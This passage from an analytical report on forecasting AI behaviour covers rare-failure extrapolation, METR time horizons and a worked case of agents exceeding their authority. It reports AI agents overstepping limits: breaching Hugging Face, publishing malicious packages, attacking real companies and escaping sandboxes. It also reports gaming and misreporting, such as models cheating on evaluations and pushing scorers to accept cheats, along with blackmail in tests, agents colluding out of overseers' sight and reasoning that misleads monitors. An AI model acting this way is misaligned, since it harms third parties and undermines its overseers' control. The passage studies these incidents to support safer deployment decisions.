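The judge may also have skewed the ranking, because it is an OpenAI model and may rate replies higher when they follow OpenAI's rules. Repeating the ranking with o3 as the judge changed almost nothing, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

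### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could include a larger share of risky conversations and then correct for this. For example, if risky conversations are 1% of all conversations but half of the sample, each failure found in them would count as one fiftieth of a failure.

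Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also use how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour, whereas the rule of three uses only the fact that a test had no failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, p. For a fixed answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the network gives to each word.

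They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let ψₙ be the score that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share lies on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψₙ for a much larger n, and convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

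Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the most dangerous one would elicit the misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though the test would probably have contained no failures.

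The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm, −(x − μ)/β, is a straight line with slope −1/β. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this type, but Jones and colleagues expect them to because training results follow a similar pattern. Their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

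The method was tested on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects, using Claude models from 2024. It used at most 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the real value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of 10. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

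Many small risks can add up to a large one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. When they started from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer in cases where that probability had stayed below 50% in the test. The average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

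The method depends heavily on a few prompts. If the most dangerous prompt in the example had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%. Using ten scores instead of two makes the line more stable, but ten is still few, and the test may be too small to reach the range where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

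The method also assumes that prompts in the test and prompts after release come from the same source. Attackers change their prompts when an attack fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. If developers later give a chatbot access to a company's files, prompts that were harmless in the test may also become dangerous, and the old scores don't show which ones.

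## Extrapolating to larger and later systems

Developers can replay conversations only with a model they have already trained. To forecast what later systems will do, they must extend a pattern found in earlier ones. This works only if the causes of the pattern still operate and the test still measures the same thing. Between generations, developers usually change the training data, the rewards and the surrounding software as well as the model's size.

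METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because it found no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in its environment. The model's test results also fit the trend from earlier models. This argument wouldn't apply to a successor trained by a new method.

Forecasters can test a pattern on past generations of models by fitting it to earlier ones, predicting how a later one behaves, and comparing the prediction with the result.

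### The time-horizon curve

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure for forecasts of this kind. It is a formal model that describes each agent by two numbers and leaves out how the agent works. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

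p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

On METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. For p to be 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must be 1/4, so β is about 0.585. The curve then gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds.

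These figures assume that how long a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI system, that METR's time estimates are accurate, and that new tasks resemble the ones in the test. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, so someone who knew the project would often be faster.

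The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Where the curve strains

The curve becomes less believable towards its ends. For Claude Opus 4.5, it implies that the agent is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method.

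Failures on easy tasks can inflate the estimate for long ones. In March, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to show it succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks.

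A mistake in METR's fitting procedure had a similar effect. The procedure penalised large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. Correcting this in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The worked figures for Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

Other reasonable choices matter more. Fitting different curves can lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. No task was longer than 30 hours.

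*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questioned whether a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The paper reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models, estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

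Part of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore come from models crossing this easy stretch. The stretch can't explain the later growth, which happened entirely above it. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours ten months later, which is a doubling about every four months.

### Testing the trend on a later model

METR also plots horizons against release dates. Each agent's curve does not include dates, so the exponential growth in horizons is a separate finding, and that growth could stop even if the curves remained accurate.

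METR's January post gave three doubling times: 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly afterwards, about 75 days after Claude Opus 4.5, so it provides a small back-test. Starting from the January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the forecasts are:

| Assumption | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Estimate of 12 hours, divided by the forecast |
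|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 hours | 1.7 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 7.9 hours | 1.5 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.6 hours | 1.3 |

All four forecasts were too low, and the one based on the fastest trend came closest. Applying the March correction to Claude Opus 4.5 as well would lower the forecasts by up to a fifth and make the errors larger.

But the evidence for the fastest trend is weak. Without the public tasks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 11 minutes, which almost matches the slowest trend. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, so the starting point was uncertain by more than the difference between the trends, and a single new model isn't enough to show which trend is right.

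The choice matters more over longer periods. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17. METR's change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly by lowering the horizon estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made about a month before the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster's 20th percentile was 15 hours. An estimate of 12 hours so early in the year suggested that the forecast was too cautious, but we can't tell by how much from METR's January tasks, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a test can't distinguish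 between two models that both get nearly everything right. Measuring long trends therefore requires combining several tests, which introduces further assumptions.

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models' hacking abilities had also exceeded the trends it had fitted to earlier models.

### Why the rate of growth may change

METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* disputes that the data can determine the shape of the growth. Curves that are similar over past data can give very different forecasts for next year, so forecasters also need to know what causes the growth.

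*METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed of growth to reinforcement learning, for which developers had previously used little computing power. They could increase that amount quickly while it was a small share of the total, but not once it becomes a large share. The essay therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

AI systems' contribution to research could have the opposite effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an index of Anthropic's benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that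 faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration. If the acceleration comes from AI systems speeding up research, better systems could speed it up further, but growth that depends on rising budgets will slow when budgets stop rising.

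The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

### From checkable tasks to other work

Even if a trend continues on a test, it can be a poor guide to performance on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Developers can use these checks as rewards in training, so progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

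Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both call for more of a researcher's judgement than repairing code does.

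Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

The gap partly comes from how people measure time. An expert who knows the field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers would take, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The benchmark figure is itself extrapolated, using an approximate relation between time horizons and a general index of ability. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but the comparison is still a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast what agents can do in a company's ordinary work.

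### Predicting one task at a time

Even on METR's own tasks, a 50% success rate can be an average of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it never does. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore of little use for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

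In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou and colleagues try to predict whether a model will succeed on each individual task. They rate the task's demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning, on 18 scales, and use the model's results to estimate how much of each demand it can handle. Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour, but one requires obscure chemistry and the other a long chain of deductions. The time-horizon curve gives an agent the same chance of success on both, whereas a profile of its abilities could predict that it will pass one and fail the other.

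The researchers tested this with 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. Predictions based on the ratings were more accurate than those from programs trained directly on the text of the questions. The advantage was greatest on kinds of task and benchmarks left out of the fitting.

This is better evidence for extrapolating to new tasks than to new models. The method can predict what a new model will do only after somebody has run the model on enough tasks to estimate its abilities. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would have to extrapolate each ability separately, with the same doubts about growth rates. Estimating more numbers for each model can also add noise. When METR compared ways of predicting results on held-out families of tasks, the most accurate was a logistic curve with the same β for every model.

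### Ability and inclination

A time horizon is meant to measure an agent's ability, which is what it can do when it tries. Its inclination is what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a forecast that a future agent will be able to delete a failing test is about ability, while a forecast that it will delete the test instead of reporting the problem is about inclination.

An agent's inclinations can spoil a measurement of its ability. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends on how METR treats such runs:

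| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these numbers measures what the model could have done if it had followed the rules. An agent that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Discarding the runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust.

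METR relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other models. This was a reasonable way to interpret an unclear result, but it means the conclusion cannot also serve as a test of the trend.

Inclinations are less likely than abilities to follow steady trends. Developers nearly always want more ability, so successive changes tend to increase it. Inclinations depend more on which behaviour a developer happened to reward, and one change in training can reverse them. For example, Claude Opus 4 frequently resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test, but recent Claude models no longer do so there, so extrapolating from Opus 4 would have given the wrong prediction.

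Progress isn't always in the direction developers want, either. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely capable but poor at working out what users want, and worries about reward hacking. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the high rate of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some evidence suggests that inclinations carry over between models. In OpenAI's deployment data, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's fairly well, with exceptions such as calculator hacking. But these data cover only successive releases from one company. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more consistent preferences, but consistency doesn't determine what a model will prefer. No comparable evidence shows that a rate of misbehaviour measured in small models predicts the rate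 in much larger ones.

A fall in measured misbehaviour is also hard to interpret, because models might be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better, and extrapolating the trend doesn't help to tell which. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

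Forecasts of ability can still contribute to forecasts of behaviour. Suppose our coding agent has Claude Opus 4.5's curve, and its successor has twice the horizon and the same β. The successor would be unable to complete 21% of one-hour tasks, down from 29%. That predicts how often it will have a reason to delete a test, but the developer has to measure again how often it does so.

### Forecasting before the evidence is in

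Companies and governments often can't wait for better evidence. A developer has to build its monitoring before it knows exactly what the next model can do, and a law may take longer to pass than a model takes to train. Refusing to extrapolate usually means planning for systems like today's, which amounts to forecasting that later systems will be similar. That forecast was the worst of the four in the back-test with Claude Opus 4.6.

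Decision-makers should rely on the forecast in proportion to its track record. A company might use the fastest plausible trend to decide when its safeguards must be ready, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. But it shouldn't use the same trend to promise customers that the next agent will finish a week's work alone.

Forecasters should publish enough for others to check their forecasts: the date of the last data, the models included, the range of tasks, how they treated cheating, and the results under several growth rates. They should also report how well the same method would have predicted earlier models, and what result would make them abandon the trend. In another January post from METR (2026), one of the time horizon's main authors says that many people overstate its precision. Giving a single date or doubling time encourages this mistake.

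For example, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a forecaster could have started from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and predicted 43 hours for February 2027 using the trend since 2019, or 209 hours using the trend since 2024. The forecaster would have had to say that both figures were for software tasks with automatic scoring. METR's longest task at the time was under 30 hours, so the forecaster would also have had to name a new test that could show which figure was closer.

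## Working through a case of agents exceeding their authority

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its coding agent work overnight, unsupervised and with open internet access. Its reviewer has to judge whether a frontier agent given a task will sometimes act on systems it wasn't authorised to touch. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems, so the reviewer can compare results from stand-ins with real outcomes.

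### Stating the claim

For the company's agent, the six strengths of claim are:

1. It could enter an outside system without permission.
2. It will do so when it can't complete its task by permitted means and another route is open, because it keeps pursuing the task.
3. The next version will do so less often.
4. It will do so in 5 of every 100,000 sessions, within a factor of two.
5. It will do so in at most 1 of every 10,000 sessions.
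6. It will never do so.

"Authorised" needs a definition too. In July, the UK's AISI gave agents a hacking exercise that listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI meant to authorise attacks only inside its simulated network, but didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet access it had given them. An agent could therefore go against AISI's intentions without breaking a written rule. The reviewer should count every action that went against AISI's intentions, and note whether it also broke a written rule. If none did, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent them.

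### What happened on real systems

In the largest incident, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own security evaluations in July. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

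Anthropic found four incidents, all in security exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after the test had automatically shut down the model's target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for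 giving up didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of its July exercise in which agents had live internet access and the developers' security filters were switched off. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI also learned from Irregular, a testing company, that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular had wrongly told the model that it was offline.

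All of these incidents happened during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists this break-in among recent incidents from tests of AI systems, but doesn't describe the test. So the reviewer has no case from ordinary use, which would deserve far more weight.

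Earlier assessments had given some warning. A week before AISI discovered its own incident, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* noted that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model had emerged only after a 24-hour review, during monitored internal use. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to its research environment more than two months earlier.

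But these warnings were mostly about milder behaviour. Anthropic says its pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The earlier evidence therefore supported the claim that agents could exceed their authority, but was a poor guide to how far they would go.

### What theory and model organisms contributed

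The power-seeking theorems gave a reason to expect this kind of behaviour. Access and credentials are useful for many tasks, so an agent that plans towards an outcome may try to get them. The theorems couldn't show whether these agents plan this way, or when they would stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, which is hard to explain if it valued only completing the task.

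Anthropic also tested a model organism, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment is good evidence that learning to reward hack can make such an attack more likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents acquired the behaviour in the same way.

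Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked, but it had already attacked real systems in a different exercise. The fact that a model doesn't attack in one simulation is therefore only weak evidence that it won't attack in another.

Tests on simulated networks can also measure a model's ability separately from its inclination. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that both models succeeded in every uninterrupted run of AISI's hardest network test. AISI had switched off internet access, which was safer but meant the test couldn't show whether either model would have attacked anything outside the simulated network.

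### Simulated and real results side by side

In September, AISI reported how a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra behaved in a full simulation, again with its security filters off. AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others install. Anthropic ran its own simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution 150 times per model.

| Test | What counted | Share of runs |
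|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated internet | A completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action on an outside system | All seven models 8.2% (10 of 122), Mythos 5 21% (9 of 43), GPT-5.6 Sol 3% (1 of 35) |
| Anthropic, simulated internet | At least one severely harmful action | Mythos 5 82%, Mythos 5.1 33%, Opus 5 31% |

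The 8.2% comes from a small sample. One common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every true rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors:

|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/122)

The solution is every rate from about 4.5% to 14.4%. At 4.5%, for example, 1.96 standard errors is 3.7 percentage points, which is the distance from 4.5% to 8.2%.

This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's only run with unsanctioned actions involved a login token that another company's agent had left in public. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 41 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

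The 8.2% also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 accounted for 35% of the runs but nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even if every model had behaved the same way.

Only two models appear in both the live and the simulated results. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3% in simulation and 3% on the live internet, but the two tests counted different things. Neither of its live actions was a completed supply-chain attack, so by the simulation's standard its live result was 0 of 35, which is consistent with a true rate of 6.3% or one close to zero. Mythos 5 did much worse in Anthropic's simulation than on the live internet. One likely reason is that an AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke misbehaviour.

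### Why none of these is a deployment rate

The rate of incidents in deployment also depends on how often customers put an agent in such a situation. Suppose the company's agent behaved exactly like the agents in AISI's live runs whenever it met the same conditions. If 1 session in 100 met them, the company should expect 82 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If 1 in 10,000 did, it should expect fewer than one. The true frequency is unknown, and the forecasts for these two values differ by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of about three between the ends of the sampling interval.

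The conditions were unusual. The agents had instructions to hack something, their filters were off, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic found that the filters in one of its products would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and office settings are closer to the company's intended use. In these tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. This result compares two models across several kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't give a rate of unauthorised access either.

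Astra looks much less safe than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but safer in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved but left out independent findings that undercut this claim.

Anthropic's results also vary with the kind of work. In its simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6. In simulated software and data work, Opus 5 tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 15% of runs, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. Anyone forecasting that the next version will exceed its authority less often therefore has to specify the kind of work.

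### Which explanation fits

At least three explanations could account for the incidents, and they predict different things elsewhere:

| Explanation | Shown that the target is real | Told that the target is off limits | In ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues its task or score at any cost | Carries on | Carries on | Crosses boundaries whenever they block the task |
| It misreads what it may do | Carries on | Stops | Does so only where permission is unclear |
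| It believes that nothing is real | Stops | Probably stops, since exercises have rules too | Rarely does so, unless its surroundings look artificial |

In July, Anthropic favoured the third explanation because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. To test the explanations, its researchers replayed the incidents from points before the harmful actions, changed the evidence given to the model, and recorded what it did next.

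Opus 4.7 fitted the second explanation. It already described its target as a real company, and further evidence of this barely changed the share of replays in which it acted against the target, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

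Mythos 5 was harder to explain. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, evidence that its surroundings were real raised the share in which it said they were, or might be, real from 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without that evidence. This is strong evidence that a sincere belief in a simulation was not the whole explanation. But the model did not pursue its task regardless of the consequences either. When one line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

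Two other results suggest that the task influenced how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result separately, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within scope also became less effective within a few turns, stopping the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

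The internal research model stopped every time researchers put the belief that its target was real directly into its reasoning. In the original run, it had also stopped after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When the researchers offered it a way to end the task without a penalty, it gave up every time at the point where its target disappeared.

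The Hugging Face attack fits the pursuit of a score better. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat in the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating. METR, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, said the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This interpretation rests on the agents' records from 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Replays like Anthropic's would strengthen it.

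AISI's simulation gives some evidence that misreading the scope doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. But AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results, so the third explanation remains possible for Astra.

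No single explanation fits every record. The most plausible account is a combination, in which an agent keeps looking for a way to finish a blocked task and, when unsure whether it has permission or whether the situation is real, assumes whatever lets it continue. Clear and recent prohibitions usually stop it. Anthropic's replays are the best evidence for this, but they begin partway through a run, so some of the behaviour may come from the model continuing what it had already started.

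The company can test this account by giving its own agent an impossible coding task in an isolated copy of its software, stating the limits either once at the start or again before each risky step. If the account is right, the agent should try to get out less often when the limits are repeated. The company should judge the agent by its actions, because its reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when researchers removed those claims.

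### A written judgement

A frontier agent can act on outside systems that its operator never meant it to access. This is more likely when its task has no permitted solution, the agent can reach the internet, and the limits of its permission are unclear.

*Context of use.* The company is deciding whether to rely on its coding agent's own restraint during unattended overnight sessions with open internet access. The decision doesn't cover supervised sessions or sessions limited to a list of approved sites.

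Models from two developers attacked real systems in several separate tests. In replays, explicit prohibitions and clear statements that a target was real greatly reduced the attacks. In simulations of ordinary software work, models also tried to leave the sandbox, though some did so far more often than others.

The weakest part of the argument is its applicability to this case. Every reported incident happened during testing, and in those with detailed accounts, the agents were doing security exercises with filters off or reduced. The company's agent will write software with its filters on, and nobody has measured how often its work creates similar conditions.

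We have high confidence that the behaviour is possible, moderate confidence that a blocked task and unclear permission are important causes, and low confidence in any prediction that the next version will be better or worse. The evidence doesn't justify giving a rate or upper limit for how often the company's agent will do this, or claiming that it never will.

We recommend limiting the agent's connections to approved sites, giving it a way to report that a task is impossible, and logging every attempt to exceed these limits, rather than relying on the agent's restraint.

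Several developments would change this judgement. A confirmed case of an agent breaking into an outside system while working for a customer would be direct evidence of the risk in ordinary use. If METR's independent investigation of the Anthropic incidents found a different cause, the second sentence of the claim would need revision. If 3,000 independent, reliably logged overnight sessions passed without an attempt, that would support an upper limit of about 0.1% per session for similar work. A new model, new tools or new standing instructions would require a fresh review.
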